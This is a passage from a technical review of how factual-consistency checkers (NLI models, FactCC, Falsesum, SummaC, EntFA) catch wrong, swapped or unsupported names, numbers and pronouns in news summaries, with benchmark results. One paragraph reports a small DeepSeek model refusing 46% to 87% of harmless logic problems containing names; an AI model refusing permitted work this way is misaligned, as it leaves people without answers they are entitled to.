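The replacement names and numbers come from the same article. In one example, "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux", and in another a debt of $12.6 million becomes $3.45 million. FactCC is therefore trained on misused names from the article, but not on invented names like Helen Forsyth.

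The procedure produced 1,003,355 examples, about half of them inconsistent. After training on them, BERT had a balanced accuracy of 74.15% on the 503 hand-labelled summary sentences, compared with 51.51% after training on MNLI. It also put 30.0% of Falke and colleagues' sentence pairs in the wrong order, compared with 35.9% for BERT trained on ordinary NLI data. The improvement can't be attributed to the name swaps alone, because the new data also used whole news articles as premises.

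A version called FactCCX also marks the words it considers wrong. One summary said that the publicist Angela Moore was resting at home, but the article said this about the musician B.B. King. FactCCX marked the wrong part of the sentence. Its balanced accuracy was slightly lower, at 72.88%, but people who saw its highlights finished checking 21% faster and agreed with one another more often.

Random swaps can produce errors that are obvious without the article, such as a sentence that calls Bordeaux a football coach. *Falsesum* tested this by training a model on FactCC's data without showing it the articles. The model still got 82% of the labels right, compared with about 51% for guessing. A checker can therefore do well on this data by learning to recognize altered sentences.

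Newer datasets still use swaps and only partly avoid this problem. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), on translation errors, replaces a name only with another of the same type. It also swaps subject and object, as in "The client contacted the manager", but does not swap pronouns, because a misplaced "him" would reveal the change. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) replaces names in passages for question answering and lists implausible results among its limitations, such as a foreign city in the phrase "born in [City], Illinois". It also leaves pronouns unchanged when the person they refer to changes.

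### VitaminC: changing the evidence

VitaminC keeps the claim the same and changes the evidence. For *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) collected Wikipedia edits that changed a fact. For each edit, annotators wrote one claim that the old sentence supported and the new one refuted, and another for which the reverse was true.

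One edit changed the sales figure for the Toyota Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The claim that Prius sold more than 5 million units is false given the old sentence and true given the new one. The sentences are otherwise almost identical, so counting shared words doesn't help, and neither does recalling the sales figure from earlier training. The annotators also avoided copying exact figures where they could, which forces a model to compare quantities.

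Real edits mostly concern facts that change often, such as case counts and sales. To cover other facts, annotators took claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER and rewrote the evidence to reverse the verdict. The full dataset has about 326,000 claim-evidence pairs from real edits and 163,000 from rewritten evidence.

A model trained only on FEVER changed its verdict in 56% of cases when given the opposing evidence. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86%. For a model trained on MNLI, adding VitaminC raised the figure from 57% to 86%, with no loss of accuracy on MNLI itself. The MNLI-trained model's accuracy on claims that people had written to fool fact checkers also rose, from 50% to 70%. This helps explain why the NLI model in SummaC did so much better on whole articles after it was also trained on VitaminC.

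These figures cover changed facts in general, with no separate result for people's names. In one encouraging example, an edit to a boxer's biography changed the description of his father from Puerto Rican to African American, and the classifier correctly rejected a generated claim that still called the father Puerto Rican.

VitaminC also gives a reason to doubt the value of training on simpler swaps. In Schuster and colleagues' tests, a model trained on PAWS, a paraphrase dataset made partly by scrambling words and names, had an F1 of 93 on PAWS but only 60 at identifying Wikipedia edits that changed a fact. On that task, a measure of how many characters had changed scored 64, and a model trained on Wikipedia edits scored 83.

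### Falsesum: writing more plausible errors

*Falsesum* describes a program that writes false summaries. It first extracts who did what from an article and its reference summary, and blanks out part of the reference. A language model, T5, learns to fill the blanks correctly from a list of options. To produce errors, the researchers remove the correct answers from the list.

For an intrinsic error, T5 fills the blank with something else from the article. "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" becomes "Many of the children face federal fraud charges", which puts real people from the story in the wrong role. For an extrinsic error, T5 makes up new material. These false summaries look more natural than FactCC's. A model that didn't see the article could tell them from real summaries only 69% of the time.

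The researchers trained RoBERTa on MNLI plus 100,000 examples from one other dataset, and averaged its results over four tests of summary checking:

| Added to MNLI | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.43% |
| DocNLI | 55.35% |
| FactCC | 69.02% |
| Falsesum | 74.17% |

DocNLI also has long premises, so longer training texts alone do not explain the gain. Leaving out the intrinsic errors lowered the score from 74.17% to 69.14%, while leaving out the extrinsic ones lowered it to 71.95%. The larger drop for intrinsic errors fits the tests, which lean towards CNN/DailyMail, where these errors are more common.

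The FactCC-trained model was especially weak on a group of summaries that copied heavily from the article. It passed most of them and scored close to chance. The model trained on Falsesum data did much better on the same group. This result matters for checking names because a summary that swaps two councillors' names can otherwise copy the article almost word for word.

The generated labels are noisy. When the researchers checked 200 summaries labelled false by hand, 14% of those meant to have an intrinsic error and 19% of those meant to have an extrinsic one were consistent, sometimes because T5 had guessed the missing words correctly.

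### Tests from 2025 and 2026

A search found no study that repeats the changed-name test on current NLI models, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from related tasks.

The most detailed results are for numbers. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) altered true claims from fact-checking websites so that the evidence no longer supported them, then asked language models for a verdict. In one version they replaced a number with random digits of the same length. In another they wrote a wrong number in words, such as "fifteen" where the claim had "12".

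| | Unaltered true claims accepted | Random digits rejected | Wrong number in words rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 79% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 97% | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 89% | 86% |

Wrong numbers written as words were harder for all four models, although the gap was small for GPT-5. GPT-5 rejected 24% of the unaltered true claims, so it may have rejected some of the altered ones for reasons unrelated to the number. All four are large general-purpose models from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, and the results do not carry over directly to small NLI classifiers.

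*Halluverse-M^3* (2026) found that wrong entities were easier for language models to detect than any other type of error, including wrong relations, in every language and task it covered. Wrong entities were harder to detect in dialogue summaries than in short answers, where there is less text to check.

There is less evidence on small checkers. *PlainQAFact* (2025) swapped medical terms in plain-language summaries, and its own question-answering method separated the altered summaries from the originals significantly better than SummaC or AlignScore did. This suggests that these checkers miss some substitutions, although medical terms are not people's names. Katwe and colleagues give a single example, in which a summary credits Johns Hopkins University with a study from the Mayo Clinic. AlignScore gave the summary 0.61, a middling score that would pass a lenient threshold.

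Extra training can help, though mostly on material similar to the training data. In *FISCAL* (2025), training a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck on synthetic financial data raised its F1 from 67 to 86 on claims of the same kind. On two outside financial datasets, its F1 rose less, from 60 to 71 and from 53 to 61.

A checker's score should also stay steady when the wording changes but the facts do not. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) tested such edits and found that every metric's score changed, though MiniCheck's changed very little. A drop in score after a name change is therefore convincing evidence that the model detected the change only if it is larger than the drop after a harmless rewording.

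### Rare and non-Western names

Names from some countries are more likely to go unchecked, because the NER software misses them. Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *Entity-Switched Datasets*, replaced the people in CoNLL2003's news stories with common names from the world's most populous countries and left the rest of the text alone. These are the shares of name words that BERT found:

| Names | Found |
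|---|---|
| Common US names | 99.7% |
| Indian | 98.8% |
| Nigerian | 90.2% |
| US names chosen to be difficult | 88.5% |
| Indonesian | 85.8% |
| Vietnamese | 84.2% |

The models did almost as well on Indian names as on common US ones. They did worse on the difficult US group, which included Native American and African American names and names like "Madison" and "Brown", than on Nigerian names, so the divide is not simply between Western and other names. Agarwal and colleagues suspected that the models recognised names they had seen in training and made too little use of context. The newer *FLUKE* (2025) also found differences between regions, but in most cases its models identified names from non-English-speaking places more easily.

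It is unclear whether NLI models judge rare or non-Western names less accurately once the software has found them, because no direct test turned up. The closest is *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which gave language models logic problems with names from seven nationality groups or with the letters X and Y. For 23 of 29 models, accuracy with every group's names was within 4.7 points of accuracy with letters. A small DeepSeek model was 13 to 34 points worse with names, largely because it refused to answer. Its refusal rate ranged from 46% with Indian names to 87% with Japanese names.

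A newsroom could test the checker on its own articles by replacing a name in a faithful summary. The entailment score should fall sharply if the newsroom changes the name only in the summary, but should barely change if it makes the same replacement in the article too. Repeating the test with names from different countries would show whether the checker works equally well for all of them.

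## Which entity errors in summaries are caught, and which are missed?

Sentence-pair tests show whether a model can detect a changed name. Summaries usually allow more kinds of error, because the wrong word may be a job title, a year or a pronoun, and the sentences around it may all be correct. How well name matching and NLI work depends on the kind of error.

### How researchers sort the errors

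Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, sorted errors by the part of the text that is wrong. They illustrate the types with a short passage about vaccines. In it, the US drug regulator (the FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak, and scientists doubt that a COVID-19 vaccine will be ready this year. These are simplified versions of their examples:

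| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The verb | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine. |
| Entity | The subject, the object or a description of either | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
| Coreference | A pronoun or other reference | "They" with no earlier mention of the scientists |
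| Discourse link | The order or cause of events | Human trials came before the DNA sequencing. |
| Out of article | The source has no such information | China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. |
| Grammatical | The sentence is too garbled to check | The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started. |

Pagnoni and colleagues had people label errors in 2,250 summaries by older systems (BART was among the newest). They found at least one error in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries. The most common types were entity and coreference errors on CNN/DailyMail, and out-of-article and entity errors on XSum.

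*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combines nine datasets of labelled summaries into a benchmark called AggreFact. It classifies errors coarsely, as either intrinsic or extrinsic and as occurring in either a noun phrase (a subject, an object or the object of a preposition) or a predicate (mainly the verb). Noun phrase errors include both wrong names and wrong ordinary nouns.

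Results by error type are approximate because people often disagree about an error's type. In Pagnoni and colleagues' study, when all three annotators agreed that a sentence was wrong, their agreement on the category was only 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tang and colleagues found that one dataset had more intrinsic errors for BART's XSum summaries, while another had more extrinsic noun phrase errors for the same model.

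### BUMP and its two measures

The most useful test for comparing error types is BUMP, a set of 889 pairs of summaries that differ by one error. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) gave online workers CNN/DailyMail articles with their reference summaries and asked them to introduce a single error with as small an edit as possible. The researchers specified the type of error for 693 pairs and let the workers make any error they liked for the other 196.

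The researchers used two measures. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the checker gives the edited summary a lower score than the original. ROC AUC also compares faithful and unfaithful summaries of different articles. Suppose a checker gives these invented scores:

| | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Article A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Article B | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Consistency is 100%, because the edited summary scores lower than the original in both pairs. The AUC is 75%, because only three of the four comparisons are correct. The original for article B scores lower than the edited summary for article A. A newsroom has no corrected copy to compare a summary with, so AUC is closer to the problem it faces.

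These are the results for SummaC and dependency arc entailment when the researchers specified the type, in per cent:

| Error | Pairs | Consistency: SummaC | Consistency: arcs | AUC: SummaC | AUC: arcs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic entity | 115 | 79.1 | 93.9 | 57.5 | 67.7 |
| Intrinsic entity | 128 | 75.8 | 88.3 | 58.0 | 70.1 |
| Extrinsic circumstance | 78 | 73.1 | 85.9 | 59.3 | 61.0 |
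| Intrinsic circumstance | 82 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 57.2 | 63.7 |
| Coreference | 98 | 46.9 | 86.7 | 50.1 | 60.8 |

"Entity" here covers any subject or object and its description, so changing "homegrown players" to "foreign players" or changing an amount of money counts as an entity error. None of these figures is for errors in names alone.

Both methods usually lower the score when an entity is wrong, but neither separates good summaries from bad ones well. Nearly all 12 measures in the study had an overall AUC between 50% and 70%. On a comparable set of CNN/DailyMail summaries with errors made by programs, most scores were between 70% and 84%, so the human edits were harder to detect.

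Averaging scores over sentences probably explains part of the gap between consistency and AUC, because a summary with one wrong name can still score higher than a faithful one that paraphrases heavily.

Ma and colleagues concluded that extrinsic entity errors were generally the easiest to detect when they specified the error type, and that intrinsic errors were harder overall. The difference is clearest for measures that count shared words. ROUGE-2, used here to compare the summary with the article instead of a reference summary, had a consistency of 86.1% on extrinsic entity errors and 65.6% on intrinsic ones. For SummaC and arc entailment, the gap is only three to six points, which could be chance with groups of this size, and both methods have a slightly higher AUC on the intrinsic errors.

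When workers chose their own errors, arc entailment's consistency fell to 79.0% on extrinsic entity errors and 64.3% on intrinsic ones, while SummaC stayed at about 79% on both. This part had only 28 intrinsic pairs, but the drop suggests that the results depend on how subtle the errors are.

### A name that is not in the article

Chan, Zeng and Ji (2023), in *Interpretable Automatic Fine-grained Inconsistency Detection in Text Summarization*, give an example from a report about a house fire in Canada. Marcy Smith's son David saw the flames while on FaceTime with his father. In the faulty summary, he is on FaceTime with "Maggie Smith".

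If a summary reports a call to Maggie Smith and the article contains "Smith" but not her full name, a search for the full name would catch the error. The lenient rule in precision-source would miss it, because it accepts a match on "Smith" alone. An NLI model should give the sentence a low entailment score, since nothing in the article supports a call to Maggie Smith.

Completely new names are easy to detect in a paired test. In one BUMP pair, a worker changed "Claire Nugent" to "Tim Horton", and 11 of the 12 measures gave the edited summary a lower score. Another worker changed Nugent's old record player in the same summary to a black and white TV, which fits the story's 1960s theme. Only four measures, including SummaC, lowered the score for that edit.

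AggreFact shows how often the methods flag errors made by summarisation programs. These are the shares of summaries with a noun phrase error that each method flagged, in per cent:

| | CNN/DailyMail, extrinsic | CNN/DailyMail, intrinsic | XSum, extrinsic | XSum, intrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS | 81.8 | 66.1 | 48.6 | 50.0 |
| SummaC-Conv | 76.4 | 62.8 | 64.5 | 54.1 |
| Arc entailment | 67.7 | 59.6 | – | – |

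Tang and colleagues left out arc entailment on XSum because the version they used was trained on some of the same summaries. The figures don't count false alarms, so a method could score well by flagging too much.

SummaC-ZS missed about half of the extrinsic noun phrase errors on XSum. This is a serious weakness because about 70% of the errors in AggreFact's XSum summaries are extrinsic. A name search is most useful for catching extrinsic errors, although it will also flag names that are correct but unsupported.

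### A name from the article in the wrong place

Chan and colleagues also consider a summary of the same article about the fire that says David was on FaceTime with Marcy Smith, who is his mother, when the article says he called his father. A name search misses this error, just as it misses a swap between two councillors.

An NLI model has a better chance of catching the error because the article's sentence about the call mentions only David's father. But most of the words still match, and sentence-pair tests show that models without suitable training can miss a changed name when the rest of the sentence is the same.

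On CNN/DailyMail, AggreFact shows a larger difference in detection between extrinsic and intrinsic errors than BUMP does. SummaC-ZS flagged 81.8% of the extrinsic noun phrase errors and 66.1% of the intrinsic ones. With about 200 summaries in each group, this gap is unlikely to be chance. On XSum there was almost no gap. Neither benchmark reports a separate result for swapped names.

Names and numbers seem to account for most intrinsic errors, at least on XSum. *NLI to the Rescue* (Badathala, Saxena and Bhattacharyya, 2023) found that 81% of the intrinsic errors in Maynez and colleagues' annotated summaries involved people, organisations, countries and cities, national or similar groups, or plain numbers. A checker that handled these well would therefore find most of the errors that a name search cannot.

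### The right name with the wrong role

One summary in Chan and colleagues' study mentions "West Sussex's police and crime commissioner". In the article, Katy Bourne is the commissioner for Sussex, and "West Sussex" appears only in the name of a county council. A name search would find "West Sussex" in the article and miss the error.

An NLI model has to connect several parts of the article to find this mistake. The article introduces the commissioner as "Sussex PCC Katy Bourne" and later calls her "Ms Bourne" and "she". If the model receives only a later sentence about "her authority", its input doesn't show which area she covers.

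Chan and colleagues built a detector that compares who did what to whom in the summary and the article. It found no error in this summary, and they suspect it failed to link the different references to Bourne. Their detector is a trained classifier, not an NLI check, but an NLI check that processes one sentence at a time would also miss that link.

There is little evidence on job titles in general. BUMP includes descriptions of people among its entity errors without a separate score for titles.

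### The wrong place or date

The vaccine example with the date 2014 shows why a wrong date can be hard to catch. The FDA approved the vaccine in 2019, but the passage also gives 2014 as the year of the outbreak. Nan and colleagues' name search skips dates, and a version that included them would find 2014 in the passage and pass the summary. The NLI model has to match each year with the right event, even though both years are in the same sentence.

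In BUMP, "circumstance" covers the time, duration or place of an event. For errors in these details, SummaC's consistency was 73% to 74% and arc entailment's was 86% to 87%, whether or not the wrong detail came from the article. ROUGE-2's consistency was only 51.2% when the wrong detail came from the article.

Language models also often misclassify these errors. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six large models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could identify the type of error in summaries of news and encyclopedia articles. Without an example in the prompt, the models correctly classified 57% to 76% of entity errors but only 34% to 62% of circumstance errors. A model that detected a wrong date but labeled it an entity error would be marked wrong, so these results understate how many errors the models detected. The percentages also imply that the test had only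 21 entity errors and 29 circumstance errors, and newer models may do better.

### The wrong number

In a BUMP article about a drug seizure, customs officers found nearly 250 kilograms of cocaine worth more than $105 million. The edited summary gives the value as "more than $250 million". A search for "250" would miss the error because the number appears in the article as the weight. A search for the full amount would catch it, but could also flag a correct amount written in a different format.

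An NLI model should reject the $250 million figure because the article gives a different value. BUMP counts quantities as entity errors, so it doesn't report separately how often models catch wrong numbers.

*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) describes a test of MARC, which checks meeting assistants' answers against the transcript. The researchers had GPT-5.2 add one error to each of 239 correct answers. MARC detected 93 of the 95 errors that attributed a statement to the wrong speaker (97.9%), but only 44 of the 56 changed numbers (78.6%). Number changes made up most of the 20 errors it missed, often a single wrong digit in an otherwise correct answer.

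This result is for a different kind of checker and text, but it suggests that numbers should be checked separately. A program could extract each number with its unit and the thing it measures, then compare all three with the article.

### A pronoun that refers to the wrong person

In the vaccine example of a coreference error, the summary reports the approval of the Ebola vaccine and then continues, "They say a vaccine for COVID-19 is unlikely to be ready this year." The article attributes this view to scientists, but the summary never mentions them, so it is unclear who "they" are. Name matching misses this error because "they" is not a named entity.

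SummaC compares one summary sentence with one article sentence. The summary sentence about COVID-19 looks correct on its own because the article has almost the same sentence, with "scientists" in place of "they". The checker can only detect the error if it also processes the previous sentence of the summary.

This is probably why SummaC did so badly on the 98 coreference errors in BUMP. It lowered the score in only 46.9% of pairs, and its AUC was 50.1%, about the same as guessing. Arc entailment lowered the score in 86.7% of pairs, perhaps because it processes the words of the summary in context, but its AUC was still only 60.8%.

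Pagnoni and colleagues also found that arc entailment tracked coreference and discourse link errors better than any other measure they tested. FactCC scores had almost no relationship with these errors, even though its training data included swapped pronouns. The large models in Bai and colleagues' test identified between 9% and 50% of coreference errors. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on examples from the same pipeline as the test set identified 95%, so training helps with errors of that kind. On a second test set, with errors written by a different language model, it identified 89%.

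Tests that use human edits may give too little weight to coreference errors. When BUMP's workers could make any error they liked, only one of their 196 errors was a coreference error, but Pagnoni and colleagues found that summarization programs often made such errors on CNN/DailyMail.

### A merged or misattributed quotation

A faulty summary of the library story might attribute Ruth Adeyemi's forecast to her opponent: "Tom Brandt, who voted against the closure, expects it to save £400,000 a year." The name, the vote and the amount are all in the article, so a name search doesn't catch the error.

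Splitting the sentence into claims puts the error in a claim of its own, "Tom Brandt expects the closure to save £400,000 a year". The closest article sentence begins "She expects it", so the result depends on whether the NLI model resolves "she" to someone other than Brandt.

Bai and colleagues created merged statements by taking two related sentences and attributing the actions in both to one person. They counted these errors together with wrong pronouns, so there is no separate result for merged statements.

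In tests on meetings and conversations, MARC caught nearly all the statements attributed to the wrong speaker, and *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) reports that all but one of the language models it tested detected such errors fairly well in dialogue summaries. These results may not carry over to news, because transcripts normally label each speaker, while a news article may name a person once and quote them several paragraphs later. We found no measurements of how well NLI checks detect misattributed quotations in news.

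### Older summaries are easier to check

Tang and colleagues also grouped the AggreFact summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. The newest group contains BART, PEGASUS and T5, which are now old themselves. The oldest group contains systems from before the transformer, the design behind current language models. These are balanced accuracies in per cent:

| | CNN/DailyMail: oldest | CNN/DailyMail: newest | XSum: oldest | XSum: newest |
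|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 56.1 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| Arc entailment | 69.7 | 59.4 | – | 73.1 |

On CNN/DailyMail, all three methods were about 9 to 13 points less accurate on the newest group of systems. The oldest systems made obvious mistakes, such as repeating themselves, which are easier to detect. SummaC showed no such decline on XSum.

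Accuracy also depends on the threshold. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each dataset and age group of summaries. When they used a single threshold for each method on the newest summaries, SummaC-Conv's accuracy on CNN/DailyMail fell from 70.3% to 61.0%.

In AggreFact's results by error type, about nine in ten summaries came from systems older than BART, so the 81.8% for extrinsic noun phrases on CNN/DailyMail is probably too high for newer summaries. Chan and colleagues also found that every detector they tested had a higher F1 on summaries from the oldest systems than on those from the newest.

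### Can the NLI label identify the type of error?

Badathala and colleagues suggested that each of the three NLI labels corresponds to a type of summary. Contradiction would indicate an intrinsic error, neutral would indicate an extrinsic error, and entailment would indicate no error. If this were reliable, an editor could tell from the label whether to look for a misused detail or an invented one.

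The researchers tested the idea on XSumFaith, a set of summaries annotated by Maynez and colleagues, and on an extended version called XSumFaith++. The original has few summaries without errors, so they corrected the faulty reference summaries and added paraphrases of the 500 error-free ones. They also created more intrinsic errors by replacing names with others of the same type from the article. The extended set has 22,669 examples, divided almost equally among the three classes.

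An NLI model with no extra training had an F1 of 0.75 on the three classes, and training on XSumFaith++ raised this to 0.81. On the simpler task of detecting whether a summary contains any error, the model without extra training had a balanced accuracy of 77.0% on XSumFaith, compared with 62.4% for SummaC-ZS.

The three-class results may be too favourable. About two thirds of the intrinsic errors are artificial swaps, and all the error-free examples come from only 500 summaries. The paper doesn't mention keeping all versions of a summary together in either the training or the test data. If near-copies ended up in both, the trained model had an advantage.

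There is also a problem with the mapping itself. Two summaries of the library story show why:

| Summary | Where the details come from | NLI label |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Brandt expects the closure to save £400,000 a year. | All from the article, so the error is intrinsic | Neutral, because he could oppose the closure and still expect the saving |
| The library will shut on 15 July. | The date is new, so the error is extrinsic | Contradiction, because the article gives 30 June |

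The mapping gets both wrong under Maynez and colleagues' definition of an intrinsic error. Huang and colleagues define intrinsic errors by contradiction, so the mapping is automatically correct under their definition. Badathala and colleagues also define them by contradiction, although they cite Maynez and colleagues, and the human labels in their data come from Maynez and colleagues' annotators.

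One of their artificial errors shows the same ambiguity. They changed a basketball game between Great Britain and Greece into one between Turkey and Greece and called this a direct contradiction. But BBC Sport could be covering both games, in which case the correct label would be neutral.

Real summaries can also contain both intrinsic and extrinsic errors, and the trained model tended to confuse the two in these cases. It also passed some faulty summaries because most of their content was correct. One listed the first two of three competitors correctly but named Jamie Hughes instead of Corrine Hammond as the third.

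Searching the article is a simpler way to check whether a name comes from it. The NLI label can then distinguish a statement the article contradicts from one it just doesn't support.

### Names that the summary leaves out

Checking whether the article entails the summary cannot detect a missing name. If an article supports "Ruth Adeyemi proposed the closure, and Tom Brandt voted against it", it also supports "Ruth Adeyemi proposed the closure". Leaving out Brandt hides the opposition but doesn't make the remaining statement false. Precision-source also misses omitted names, because it only counts names that are in the summary.

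One way to find omitted entities is to compare the generated summary with a human-written reference. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) defines omitted entities as those in the reference summary that are missing from the generated one. Without a reference, software could list every name in the article that the summary lacks, but most of those names would not belong in a short summary.

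Another solution is to reverse the NLI check, with the summary as the premise and an important fact from the article as the hypothesis. If the summary doesn't entail "Tom Brandt voted against the closure", it has probably left out that fact. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested a check of this kind on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary included a chosen fact and the other omitted it. The AUC was only 0.640, where 0.5 is chance.

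Their own method changes the source instead. It replaces the chosen fact with a plausible alternative, such as "two thirds" for "three quarters", and measures how much less likely a language model finds the same summary:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

S is the summary, X is the original source, X′ is the altered source, and ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. If the summary includes the fact, changing the source should make the summary less likely, so Δ should be large. If the summary omits the fact, Δ should be small.

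Averaging this over several alternatives for each fact gave an AUC between 0.764 and 0.825, depending on the language model. However, harmless rewording of the source also changed the probabilities. Subtracting that effect from the results with a single alternative lowered the AUC to between 0.591 and 0.624, no better than the reversed NLI check.

The method also requires someone to choose the fact first, and deciding which people a news summary must mention is an editorial judgement. The test facts were reasons, qualifications, quantities, and details of time, cause or comparison; names were not a separate category. It is therefore unknown how well either approach would detect that a news summary has left someone out.

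### Error types and the two checks

The percentages below are BUMP consistency scores, with SummaC first and arc entailment second. They show how often each method scored a summary lower after a worker added an error to it. Comparing two versions this way is easier than judging a summary on its own. "Measured" marks a result from an experiment, and "reasoned" marks a conclusion from how the method works.

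| Error | Name matching | NLI check |
|---|---|---|
| Name absent from the article | Catches it unless part of the name matches (reasoned) | Usually lowers the score: 79%, 94% (measured, for all extrinsic entity errors) |
| Article's names misused or exchanged | Misses it (reasoned) | Usually lowers the score: 76%, 88% (measured, for all intrinsic entity errors) |
| Right name, wrong role or title | Misses it if the words of the title are in the article or the search ignores titles (reasoned) | Should catch it if the evidence links the person to the role (reasoned) |
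| Wrong place or date, not in the article | Catches places, and dates if the search includes them (reasoned) | Usually lowers the score: 73%, 86% (measured) |
| Wrong place or date, taken from the article | Misses it (reasoned) | Usually lowers the score: 74%, 87% (measured) |
| Wrong number | Catches it only if the search includes numbers and the wrong one is not in the article (reasoned) | Should catch it, but small changes may get through (reasoned) |
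| Pronoun with the wrong antecedent | Misses it (reasoned) | Depends on the method: 47%, 87% (measured) |
| Merged or misattributed quotation | Misses it (reasoned) | Depends on linking the statement to its speaker (reasoned) |
| Name left out | Misses it (reasoned) | Misses it (reasoned) |

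## What if a name is missing from the article but correct?

A BBC article about the 2015 migrant crisis quotes a speech by "Mr Juncker" to the European Parliament. BART's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The article gives neither his first name nor his office, but both are correct. *Hallucinated but Factual!* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2022) calls such details factual hallucinations, meaning that they are true but do not follow from the article. A working entailment check should flag both, and an editor then has to decide whether to delete correct details.

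### Is a correct addition an error?

On the strict view, a correct name that is missing from the article is still a hallucination. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of summaries by language models, counts a statement as a hallucination if it departs from the source, even if it is true. For example, if a passage claims that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odourless fails. That summary contradicts its source, while the Juncker summary only adds to its source, but many researchers apply the same rule to additions. The judging prompt in *Averaging Bias* tells the model to mark a sentence as unfaithful if it contains any information from outside the source, or if the model is in doubt.

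The main argument for this rule is that readers take a summary as a report of the article. They can't tell which details came from somewhere else, and they can't verify those details by opening the article. The added details are also unchecked, unlike the article itself, which an editor has presumably checked.

Maynez and colleagues considered hallucinations acceptable if they improve the summary and are correct given the article and background knowledge, but noted that researchers had not agreed on the question. A reader who has never heard of Juncker learns more from a summary that gives his office. Human writers also add this kind of background, so a strict check can penalize their summaries.

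Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues measured this effect in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026). They compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets. When the source was the only evidence, the human summaries had a larger share of supported claims on four datasets, by about six percentage points. On the fifth, SciNews, which pairs research papers with summaries for the general public, the human summaries scored 68.9% and the models averaged 74.1%. When the checkers could also use web pages as evidence, the human score on SciNews rose to about the same level as on the other datasets.

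The instructions also differed, since the SciNews prompt invited the models to explain technical terms, while the other four prompts forbade outside information. It seems reasonable to let the task determine whether outside information is allowed. A judging prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025) explicitly allows a model to use its own knowledge unless the task requires an answer based on the context, and gives summarisation as an example of such a task.

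A newsroom could choose to allow summaries to include first names, offices and countries that are missing from the article. It would still need the strict check, because someone has to know which details came from outside the article to verify them.

### Why the article can't settle it

A plain NLI model can show that a detail lacks support, but not whether the detail is true. Take two hypotheses about the Juncker passage:

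| Hypothesis | True in 2015? | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Juncker is President of the European Commission. | Yes | Neutral |
| Mr Juncker is President of the European Council. | No | Neutral |

If a name is missing from the article and a model still gives a higher entailment score to a summary with the correct name than to one with a wrong name, the difference must come from something the model learned in training.

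It is also sometimes unclear whether an article supports a name. In another of Cao and colleagues' examples, the article places Keira Knightley's wedding in "Mazan, Provence" and the summary places it in France. The annotators counted "France" as a factual hallucination because the article doesn't mention the country. Many readers would say that the article implies it, and an NLI model might well classify it as entailed, since the people who labelled its training data could use world knowledge.

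Background knowledge does more harm when it replaces the evidence. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this by replacing the verb phrase in the premise with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. The paper also tested separately whether each model judged the hypothesis true. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9 to 2.2 times more likely to answer "entailment" wrongly when they had judged the hypothesis true. Names seemed to trigger the models' memory, although they were irrelevant to the inference.

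These models are old, and the researchers only speculated that smaller NLI classifiers might have the same bias. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) adds that the bias is harmful only when the model has not already learned that the premise is true. This is usually the case in news checking, because today's article was not in the training data. If the article mentions neither person's title, a checker with this bias would tend to pass a famous politician's title and flag a local councillor's, even if both were correct.

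### Comparing two probabilities

Cao and colleagues' method, EntFA, tries to sort names into three groups: supported, unsupported but factual, and unsupported and false. It uses masked language models, which fill in blanks in a text:

1. Find the names, dates and numbers in the summary with NER software, and blank out one of them.
2. Have a pre-trained model (BART) estimate the probability of the original name from the rest of the summary alone. This is the prior.
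3. Have a second model estimate the same probability from the rest of the summary and the article. This is the posterior. The researchers trained this model to restore names blanked out of reference summaries, mainly on XSum.
4. Record whether the name occurs in the article.
5. Find the 30 hand-labelled names with the most similar values, and let them vote on the label.

A name may consist of several tokens, so each model multiplies their probabilities:

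prior(e) = ∏ₜ P(eₜ | e₁ … eₜ₋₁, c)

posterior(e) = ∏ₜ P(eₜ | e₁ … eₜ₋₁, c, S)

Here e₁, e₂ and so on are the tokens of the name, c is the rest of the summary and S is the article. The article should make a correct name more likely, even if the name isn't in it. An article about a Commission proposal and a speech to the European Parliament makes "Jean-Claude" a good guess before "Juncker". But an article about the Sydney siege gives no reason to expect the "Waverley cafe", which another BART summary named as the scene instead of the Lindt Cafe, where the siege took place.

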